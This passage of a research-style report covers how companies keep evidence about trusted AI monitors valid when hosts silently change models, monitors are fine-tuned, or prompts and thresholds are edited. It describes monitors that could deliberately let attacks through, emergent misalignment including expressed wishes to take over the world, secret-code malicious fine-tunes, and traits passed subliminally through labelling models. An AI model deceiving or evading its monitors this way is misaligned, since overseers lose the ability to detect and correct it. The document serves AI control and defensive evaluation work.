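The repair was also a change, because Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and moved some calculations to 32 bits. It warned that a few users might benefit from adjusting one of their sampling settings. A company running a monitor on those servers would have had to compare scores after the fault and again after the repair.

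Hosts may also deliberately quantize a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but rounds nearly every weight slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists quantization among the changes that providers might make without announcing them. The paper's benchmark of small changes, TinyChange, contains no quantized models, but it includes models with a little random noise added to every weight, which has a fairly similar effect.

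Rounding a monitor's weights is unlikely to make it better at deception, so the incapability claim should normally still hold when precision drops. But if testers examined a heavily quantized copy and the host later serves the full-precision version, the monitor may be more capable than the one they tested. Ability tests should therefore use the most precise version that the company might receive.

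### Detecting a changed model from outside

A user who can't inspect the weights can still compare the model's current answers with its answers at qualification. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with large samples of generated text and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. The method can also detect a shift in the mix of models answering requests, such as the one caused by Anthropic's routing fault.

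Chauvin and colleagues use much less text. They send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token back, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They do this ten times with each version and average the log probability of each token. The test result is the average distance between the two versions' averages. To check whether this distance is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly split the twenty answers into two random groups and count how often the groups are at least as far apart as the two versions were.

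The single-letter test had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five small models. AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the single-letter test and $332 with the algebra test. However, the single-letter test needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model hosts, supplied.

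*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the returned tokens. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for most likely. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, while the first token from a border input varies among the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping any that give more than one answer.

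They also give limits on the errors. Suppose *k* tokens tie and each is equally likely to appear. The chance that *n* samples fail to show all of them is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ

With two tied tokens, three samples have a 25% chance of missing one, so a test that raised an alarm whenever a token was missing would often do so for an unchanged model. Ten samples reduce this chance to 0.2%. In this idealised case, if a change leaves only one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if none of the 50 reference samples showed the other token, and the probability of that is below one in a quadrillion.

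In practice the researchers average over five prompts with three samples each. If the prompts behaved independently, the ties on all five would look broken by chance only about once in a thousand checks. The method's AUC on TinyChange was 0.9 rather than 1, presumably because a small change doesn't always break a tie. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87.

Both teams also tried their methods on commercial services. The log probability test ran hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. The rates ranged from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. Nebius, one of the hosts, said it made changes regularly but couldn't share details. At least one of the detected changes was probably harmless, since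 it affected only the text of the tokens and not their probabilities.

The border-input test checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The host Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog: requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different one with 14 billion. A company that trusted the smaller model because it was weak would have been relying on a larger one it had never tested.

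If such a test has a 5% false alarm rate, running it hourly would produce about 438 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated checks as change-point detection, which aims to limit false alarms while still detecting real changes quickly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They compared neighbouring stretches of time, which works well for sudden jumps. A company with a qualified monitor should also compare each check with the samples from qualification, or a series of small changes could add up unnoticed.

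These tests can miss faults that affect only some requests. When 0.8% of Anthropic's requests went to the wrong servers, 100 independent test requests would have had about a 55% chance of including a misrouted one. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so tests from one account could have missed the fault.

Even a reliable alarm shows only that something changed. The company then has to rerun its labelled actions to find out whether the monitor still detects attacks. It can decide about the other two claims only after investigating what the host did.

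### Running the monitor or renting it

A company that hosts its own weights can check the hash whenever the monitor starts, keep a working copy of the old serving software, and test a new version before switching. It still has to track numerical precision, hardware and software, since a matching hash doesn't protect against a compiler bug. But only its own staff make changes, and they can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

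If users can't keep a hosted model on a fixed version, several rows of the configuration record will be blank or contain only what the host reports. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose that users manage this by writing down what the model must do, grouping tests by type of risk, and blocking any update that falls short. For a monitor, the requirements might include returning a score for every action, with separate tests for password theft, disguised code and tampering with logs. In exploratory trials on several model versions, Chishti and Oyinloye found that such targeted tests could reveal declines in performance that didn't show in overall scores.

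A company can block an update only if the host offers a choice. After a silent change, the best it can do is notice quickly, take the monitor out of service and send its cases to a person or a backup monitor. It may also need to recheck actions that the changed monitor has already passed.

If the monitor's weights are public, the company can rent the model for everyday use and keep its own copy as a reference. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention Token-DiFR, a method that compares a host's tokens with those from a trusted copy, using the same random seed or a temperature of zero. The company can also run its ability tests on the copy, where it controls the numerical precision and can fine-tune the model to see what it can do.

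The user of a closed model has to rely on the host's published tests and account of its training to support much of what it claims about the model's incapability and disposition. That may be acceptable while the host keeps the version fixed. If the host can replace the model at any time, the published evidence may describe a model the user is no longer using. In that case the user can keep measuring detection, but has little basis for treating the monitor as trusted.

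## Fine-tuning the monitor

A company that runs its own monitor can also fine-tune it. This puts more of the existing evidence about the monitor in doubt than any other change the company might make, because nobody can tell from the new weights what has changed besides the scores on the training examples.

### Why companies do it, and with what data

Most monitors are general-purpose models with a prompt. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) points out that this approach works with little training data but misses some of the robustness and accuracy that fine-tuning can bring. The company from the password example might turn to fine-tuning after several prompt rewrites have failed to stop the false alarms about nightly backups. It could have engineers label a few thousand past actions, then train the monitor on them.

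The training data are mostly pairs of a transcript and a verdict. Martin and Roger used 50,000 synthetic conversations in which a user may or may not want help with a cyberattack, and 4,000 transcripts of agents doing coding tasks, some of which include a side task that nobody requested. Real sabotage is rare, so AI models write much of this material. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that monitors tuned only on 2,000 synthetic agent transcripts, based on a written description of scheming, also detected misbehaviour in more realistic settings.

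A monitor trained on staged misbehaviour learns what staged deception looks like, and deliberate deception may look different. In one popular test, a model receives an insider tip, can trade on it in breach of company policy, and then has to answer its boss's questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model that lies in this test may only be playing a role it thinks it has been given.

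In Martin and Roger's simplest setup, the model reads a transcript and a question and answers with one token, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Training raises the probability of the correct token and ignores the rest of the text. The trained monitor's score for a new transcript is then

P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

which is the probability of "harmful" as a share of the two. In UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, the aim is to make trusted models better at monitoring without making them more able or more inclined to scheme.

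### Better at some attacks, worse at others

The gains can be large. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only to give one-token verdicts on cyberattacks. When they then let it reason before answering, its AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.94, although it had never been trained to reason about verdicts. Training on cyberattacks also improved its answers to a different question, whether an agent had done anything dangerous, by 75% as much as training directly on that question would have.

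But the trained models sometimes followed their training instead of the prompt. A model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, even when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. When the researchers showed it familiar transcripts and asked whether the user was French, it kept answering "yes" to the harmful ones. If a company fine-tunes its monitor and later edits the prompt, the edit may therefore have very little effect.

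Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems. The researchers got better results by training on the verdicts first, then on the ordinary instructions, than by mixing the two. In the mixture, the verdicts had little effect because each one contributes a single token to the training signal, while the ordinary answers averaged about 4,000 tokens.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that training a monitor to catch one kind of misbehavior can make it worse at catching another, which is a more serious problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to spot insecure code and other open violations in programming tasks. Its miss rate for those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code, where a model exploits loopholes in how people check its work, rose to 86%. Even a model trained on their full collection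 of 153,581 examples missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model. Training on examples of sycophancy and bias lowered the miss rate almost everywhere, but only because the monitor now flagged 64% to 93% of harmless answers.

Fine-tuning a monitor appears to help it catch misbehaviour that resembles the training data, but may make it worse at catching other kinds. Lie detectors have a milder form of this problem. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), when detectors for Qwen models were trained on one dataset and applied to another, they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies.

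Obvious violations are also the easiest examples to collect, so most of a company's training data will tend to cover the violations its monitor needs the least help catching. After training the monitor on backups, the company should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of attack in the detection claim.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can create the tendency that the disposition claim rules out. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers expressed a wish to take over the world. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes many other kinds.

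In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the results. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1's secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

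GPT-4o became misaligned again, most strongly on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both training runs. Three more were affected in only one run, and the smallest showed almost no effect. This is good news for trusted monitors, which are usually small.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every five steps. In most of the affected runs, the model learned the task first and became misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint retained 93% of the skill on average, and at least 90% in five of them. OpenAI doesn't give users checkpoints of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each training step,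 to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

Early stopping doesn't work on all data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the twelve open models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, and no early stopping point both prevented this and kept 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules. No schedule kept the model much better aligned without making it learn the data less well. Both results involve bad advice, which is closer than insecure code to the harm the tests measure. They suggest that the reassuring result for smaller models may hold for code but not for all other data.

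Fine-tuning can also misalign a model without safety training, which a developer might choose because it will read harmful text without objecting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o not trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the normal version when fine-tuned.

These datasets all trained models to produce harmful output. A monitor's training data describe harm but train the monitor to judge it correctly, which is close to the opposite.

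The exception is data with systematically wrong labels. Suppose the engineers label every action from the backup account harmless, including a few hundred in which testers used that account to steal files. Training would teach the monitor to call theft harmless, which is uncomfortably similar to training a model to hand over insecure code without a warning. It is uncertain whether this would cause wider misbehaviour, but checking the labels is much easier than finding out whether it does.

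In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The trained model tended to give worse answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. A disposition test made up of general chat questions might therefore miss a change in a monitor, so some of the tests should use the monitor's own prompt and the kind of transcript it saw in training.

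### When harmless data wear down refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which such data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), the damage is greatest when the new data resemble the model's original safety training. This is a concern for monitors because their training data are full of the same dangerous topics as safety training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) looks for such vulnerabilities in three guard models, which screen text for harm, after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples from a general instruction dataset.

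Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, worked out when training on harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They added alarming keywords to ordinary requests so that the model would tend to refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers. They tested whether learning to answer these requests would also make the model stop refusing requests that really were harmful.

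Fine-tuning greatly weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests only when the model had initially refused many of the training requests and had no easy way to tell them apart from harmful ones. When the researchers scattered four keywords through each training request, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of them, and after training it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. When they put the same four keywords at the end, it initially refused 94% of the training requests but later failed to refuse only 5% of harmful ones, presumably because it had learned to ignore whatever came at the end. With a single scattered keyword, it initially refused only a third of the training requests and later failed to refuse 11% of harmful ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are informative.

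Monitor training data meet the second condition only in part. Alarming words appear throughout the transcripts, as in the harmful case, but every example also has the same format and asks for a 1 or a 0. The model could learn to answer in that format without changing how often it refuses elsewhere. The company can easily check the first condition by running the original model on the training transcripts and counting how often it refuses to give a verdict. If it hardly ever refuses, fine-tuning has few refusals to remove. The risk is higher if the company also trains the monitor to write long explanations of attacks under many different prompts, and the original model often declines to write them.

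Refusals are part of the behaviour that safety training produced, so if fine-tuning has weakened them, the old disposition test results describe a different model. Weaker refusals don't necessarily make the monitor disloyal, since one that would now explain how to pick a lock could still report every theft it sees.

### Labels from another model

Labelling transcripts by hand is slow, so companies often have a stronger model do it. The most obvious danger is that the labelling model deliberately mislabels some transcripts, so a company should never let the coding agent label training data for the monitor that watches it. A less obvious danger is subliminal learning, in which a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait.

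Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, set out the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt that it loves cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researchers remove any answer that mentions the trait.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers.
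4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The effect is most reliable when both models start from the same base weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the teacher's base weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote must move the student's weights towards the teacher's. Roughly, the change that made the teacher love cats also slightly shifted its choice of numbers, and a student with the same starting weights can imitate that shift by making the same change. A model with different weights would have to fit the numbers in some other way. But shared weights are not always necessary. Hu and colleagues mention newer work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered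 a broad range of topics.

A larger model from the same family usually has different weights, so it is a fairly safe choice of labeller in this respect. A fine-tuned version of the monitor's own base model is riskier. Martin and Roger describe an efficient method that requires such a labeller, since the model reasons about unlabelled transcripts, trains on its own verdicts, and repeats. After five rounds it did nearly as well as a model trained on correct labels. But if the model tended to let certain attacks through, each round would reinforce that tendency.

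A verdict of 1 or 0 can presumably carry much less information about a hidden trait than a list of numbers or a page of reasoning. A company that uses another model's labels can reduce the risk by keeping the verdicts and discarding the explanations.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues presented SALVE, a method for detecting hidden traits in training data. It looks for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the data. SALVE first finds a string of numbers that works as such a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. It named the hidden animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best earlier method and none for the others. SALVE sometimes found the trait even in data that had not affected the student, so finding a trait doesn't prove that the monitor has changed.

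Egan and colleagues don't need to know what kind of trait they are looking for. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. A trait should appear in all of these changes to about the same degree, while the skills for each task should vary. They estimate the trait's direction as

S⁻¹ Δ̄

scaled to length one, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how much the changes differ from one another. Multiplying by the inverse of S shrinks whatever varies between datasets. The researchers then exaggerate the direction until the model starts bringing up the trait in unrelated answers, or remove it, which hardly affected performance on the tasks. But the method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

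A training penalty can also prevent subliminal learning fairly well. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student for moving away from the base model, reducing the penalty from full strength to zero over the course of training. In the number experiments, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this increase to 0.2. With maths reasoning as the training data, the penalty reduced the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths. Paraphrasing the data often failed to stop the transfer.

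Nearly all of this evidence concerns favourite animals, which are easy to test for. A tendency to give one kind of attack a low score would be much harder to notice. Egan and colleagues also cite findings that a trait can disappear when the system prompt at test time differs from the one in training. This is another reason to test the monitor with its exact prompt.

### Does learning to spot deception teach it?

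No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model that learns to recognise deception also gets better at deceiving. The incapability claim depends on the answer, so a company that fine-tunes its monitor has to run that test itself.

The nearest evidence is mixed. Martin and Roger found that training on 42,000 verdicts did not change Qwen3-8B's scores on a general-knowledge test and an instruction-following test, neither of which measures stealth. But the same kind of training taught models more than how to choose between two digits. It also improved the verdicts they gave after reasoning and made their summaries more likely to present a dangerous action as suspicious, though no more likely to mention it.

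Some research on models' internals suggests that recognising deception may be separate from producing it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception in a model's internal states doesn't guarantee success at controlling it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that different types of harmful answers come from the same mechanism. If training on verdicts doesn't change that mechanism, it may not make the monitor better at causing harm. But neither paper tracked a model while it was being trained as a monitor.

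Even a clear separation would answer only part of the question, because a monitor that knows enough about its situation needs little skill to fail on purpose. Thousands of training examples could teach it much more about its role, especially if the transcripts show which attacks earlier monitors missed or what happens after an alert. Training only on the verdict token should limit how much the model learns from the rest of the text, but leaving such details out of the data is safer.

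The company should then repeat its ability tests on both the old and the new monitor, instructing each to deceive. One suitable test would tell the monitor to let through thefts from a single account while keeping its other scores normal enough to satisfy a reviewer. If the monitor has learned to answer everything with a digit, it will fail any test that needs a conversation, even if it is capable of deception. A failure is evidence that the monitor can't deceive only if it can still hold a normal conversation, or if the testers first restore that ability with some ordinary training.

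### Comparing the monitor before and after

Almost any fine-tuning causes some change in behaviour, so the company needs a way to tell which changes its own data caused. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark for this purpose in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It uses 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, to compare each model before and after training. It leaves out questions from the same field as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, will naturally give more of it.

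EMERGE's main safeguard is a matched control, a second copy of the model trained on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. Domingues and colleagues had such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets, and these showed almost no misalignment. The team also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed, so deception can rise while the overall score barely changes.

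A monitor's training data already contain good answers, so it needs a slightly different control. The company could train a second copy on the same transcripts with the same settings but a harmless question, such as whether the code is written in Python. If the original monitor and the control each misbehave in 2% of disposition tests and the new monitor misbehaves in 6%, the verdicts or their labels are the likely cause. If the control also reaches 6%, the problem is more likely the one-token format or the training settings. The control helps to find the cause, but in both cases the new monitor is still worse than the one the company approved.

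The comparison also has to cover basic competence. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or a yes or no, as a monitor's training often does. Models trained on these sometimes answered the unsafe questions with a single letter, and an automatic safety judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A different judge could just as easily count them as refusals, which would make a broken model look safe. A company should read a sample of the answers and exclude incoherent ones from its disposition results.

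The company should also keep checkpoints from the whole training run. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a hidden trait could surge in the middle of training and then fade or reverse, so tests of the final model alone would have missed it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data and decreased later, so the earliest checkpoint isn't always the safest. With several checkpoints, the company can choose the one that has learned enough about backups and changed least in other respects.

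### Auditing the data and both models

Behaviour tests find only what testers think to ask about. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) instead gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read and summarise the data, question both models, test them with harmful requests and write code.

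The test covered eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones. In one attack, the training data taught the model a secret code, and the model gave harmful answers only to questions in that code. The agent worked out the code from a few examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The question confused the original model, but the fine-tuned model answered it, and the agent decoded the reply.

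With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious fine-tunes at a false alarm rate of 1%. Access to both the data and the models was important, since at the same false alarm rate the agent caught 23.1% when it could only read the data and 1.4% when it could only question the models. More tools didn't always help, because they also led the agent to give some harmless fine-tunes high scores. Some of these scores were justified, because the harmless training had weakened the model's refusals. When the agent had access only to the data and the models, combining ten audits into one raised the share of malicious fine-tunes it caught without any false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

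The agent did worst on subliminal learning, where the data contains nothing visibly suspicious. A clean audit therefore adds only a little support to the disposition claim, though an audit that raises an alarm is a good reason to stop. The attacks in the study came from outsiders misusing a fine-tuning service. A company training its own monitor has less reason to expect an attack, but it has more reason if another AI model wrote or labelled the data.

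### Full fine-tuning, adapters and classifier heads

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Many companies use a cheaper method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model then uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, the size Martin and Roger used, adds only 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

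A small adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially. Schreiber and Goldstein produced emergent misalignment with adapters of rank 32, and Domingues and colleagues cite work that did so with rank 1, the smallest possible. Training fewer weights can also make unwanted effects stronger. For example, Hu and colleagues strengthened subliminal learning by training only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. The main advantage of an adapter is that the company can remove it and restore the approved monitor exactly.

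The company can instead leave the model frozen and train a separate classifier head, a small extra layer that reads the model's internal activity and turns it into a score. The model's own capabilities and tendencies stay the same. A simple head can't plan, so the company mainly needs to worry about what the head learned from its labels. But the head can't explain its score, and it may detect only the sort of attack it was trained on.

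| Method | What changes | Incapability claim | Disposition claim | Detection claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Adapter | Small added matrices that alter the whole model's behaviour | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Classifier head on frozen weights | A new layer that only reads the model | Keep, if the head is simple | Check the labels | Renew |

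These entries are again judgements. The last row applies only if the model stays frozen. If the company trains the head and the model together, it is fine-tuning the model and needs new evidence for all three claims.

Since a company can switch an adapter on for some requests and off for others, it could use the adapter trained on backups only for actions from the backup account. The approved monitor would keep scoring everything else, and the evidence for it would still apply there. The backup account would then be the obvious place for an attack, so the company should test the new monitor hardest on thefts disguised as backups.

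## Changing the monitor's prompt or reasoning budget

An engineer who wants fewer false alarms about backups may prefer to rewrite the monitor's prompt, since that leaves the weights alone. There are good reasons to be lenient about such edits. The training history stays the same, so the part of the disposition claim that rests on it still holds. Anyone can compare the old and new prompts by reading them, which isn't possible with two sets of weights. If the edit goes badly, the engineer can restore the approved monitor by pasting the old prompt back. If testers have already tried many prompts to bring out the model's most worrying abilities, their results should cover the new prompt too.

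That last point depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. In Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests, adding a few sentences to the prompt greatly raised success rates, so testers who used only terse prompts would have underestimated the same models. Restoring the old prompt also doesn't catch attacks that the edited monitor already let through, so the company has to score the actions from that period again. Even a small edit can invalidate the detection claim, and none of these arguments rules that out.

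### How wording changes the scores

Most of the measurements come from research on model judges, which grade other models' text for accuracy or quality. A monitor is a judge with a narrower job, so the general patterns probably apply to monitors too, though the exact effect sizes probably don't.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under pairs of instructions that meant the same thing. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". Each judge saw each item twice with each wording, because a judge can disagree with itself even when nothing has changed. The effect of rewording is then

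agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points when they had only two answers to choose from. A suspicion score is a rating, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for monitors.

Two of the single-model results show how a company could misjudge its own monitor. Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to be a plausible monitor, gave the same rating every time it saw the same prompt, but changed a third of its ratings when the wording changed. Repeatable scores are therefore no evidence that a monitor's ratings will stay the same after a prompt edit. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same. That left little agreement for rewording to disrupt, so rewording reduced measured agreement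 by only about 5 points. A noisy monitor can therefore look insensitive to wording.

Averaging over many runs removes random variation, but not the variation caused by switching between equivalent prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, with 20 runs for each of two equivalent prompts. The sample was small, but in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, the answer that the judge preferred in most runs changed with the prompt.

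The output scale matters as well. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 different scales. To compare a score *r* from a scale running from *a* to *b* with the others, they converted it to

(*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it allowed fractions, shifted scores by about a tenth of the range and put about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts changed thirds. Toxicity is the only one of the study's three qualities that runs from none to a lot, as suspicion does. The other two run between opposites. The models also seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint, so they rated many more comments as highly toxic on those scales. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference to any of these effects.

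Suppose the company changes its monitor's scale from 0–100 to whole numbers from 1 to 5. By the formula, the old threshold of 80 corresponds to 4.2, which the monitor can't return. The company must either alert only on 5 or alert on 4 as well, and neither option matches the threshold it tested.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) studies judges of agents that use tools, which is closer to monitoring. When Qwen3-32B judged the work of a Llama model, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction cut its agreement with the correct answers by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Smaller edits, such as deleting an instruction to give full marks by default, could shift agreement by 1 to 5 points. With a different judge and agent, the effect of replacing the rubric changed in size, and on hard cases it reversed. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that improved its monitor on the old coding agent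 will also help on the new one.

Yang and colleagues found that when they asked monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer open safety violations but raised far more false alarms, possibly because transcripts in that category are full of alarming text that is easy to quote. The same request did little to help monitors detect sycophancy and bias, where the evidence tends to be spread across the whole transcript. Adding worked examples to the prompt could also reduce misses, but false alarms generally rose substantially when it did.

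### Resetting the threshold

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts a day and the company's engineers have time to audit 100. At a threshold of 80, the monitor flags 1% of the transcripts, which fits the budget exactly. An engineer then rewrites the prompt to describe disguised theft more clearly, and the same threshold now flags 250. The company also has 200 labelled attacks for testing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

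| Prompt | Threshold | Alerts per day | Attacks caught, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 100 | 164 (82%) |
| New | 80 | 250 | 176 (88%) |
| New | 88 | 100 | 150 (75%) |

Two prompts are comparable only at the same number of alerts. At the old threshold, the new prompt catches 88% of attacks, but it produces 250 alerts, more than the engineers can read. If they pick 100 at random, each alert has a 40% chance of being read, and they notice only 0.40 × 88%, or about 35%, of attacks. Raising the threshold to 88 works much better, but the catch rate is then 75%, which is lower than the old prompt's with the same amount of auditing.

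A higher threshold wouldn't always leave the company worse off than before. If the rewording had raised scores without changing their order, the new threshold would flag the same 100 transcripts and catch the same 164 attacks. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates shifts of this kind, in which judges become harsher or more generous but still rank everything the same way. Such shifts can't fully explain the effects of real rewordings, though. Some of the tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues used required judges to pick the better of two texts, and rewording changed some of those choices.

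To find the new threshold, the company can score ordinary traffic with the new prompt and take the score that 1% of transcripts exceed. The sample has to be large, because only about ten of 1,000 transcripts will score above the right threshold, and chance could easily result in 70 or 130 alerts a day instead of 100. With a day's 10,000 transcripts, the typical error is about 10 alerts. The company can collect these scores before it switches by running both prompts for a day and acting only on the old prompt's scores. It then measures the catch rate on the labelled attacks at the new threshold.

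Sometimes no threshold gives the desired number of alerts. If the monitor scores 190 transcripts at exactly 85, the number of alerts might jump from 60 to 250, with no threshold that gives a number in between. It helps to use the probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" instead of a score that it writes out. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found these probabilities far more useful when false alarms have to stay rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, using the confidence that models stated in words caught none of the target cases on several datasets.

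The UK's AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its model evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound on the actual number. A company that revises its prompt this often should hold back some labelled attacks for a final test, or it will gradually fit the prompt to the examples it tests on.

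### Planning without writing anything down

A monitor that returns only a score has very little room to plan. Before failing on purpose, it must work out everything it needs to know, from its own role to the chance of being caught, within the computation that produces the first token of its answer. A model that can do this only by writing out its reasoning can't do it when it returns only a score. The claim that a monitor is incapable of failing on purpose often depends on this limit.

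In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can work out silently. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write any chain of thought before answering. The 43 benchmarks covered maths, coding, tool use and reasoning about scheming, among other things. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the time people need for each question. The model's 50% time horizon is the time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Where they had no human times, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7.

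GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If this trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

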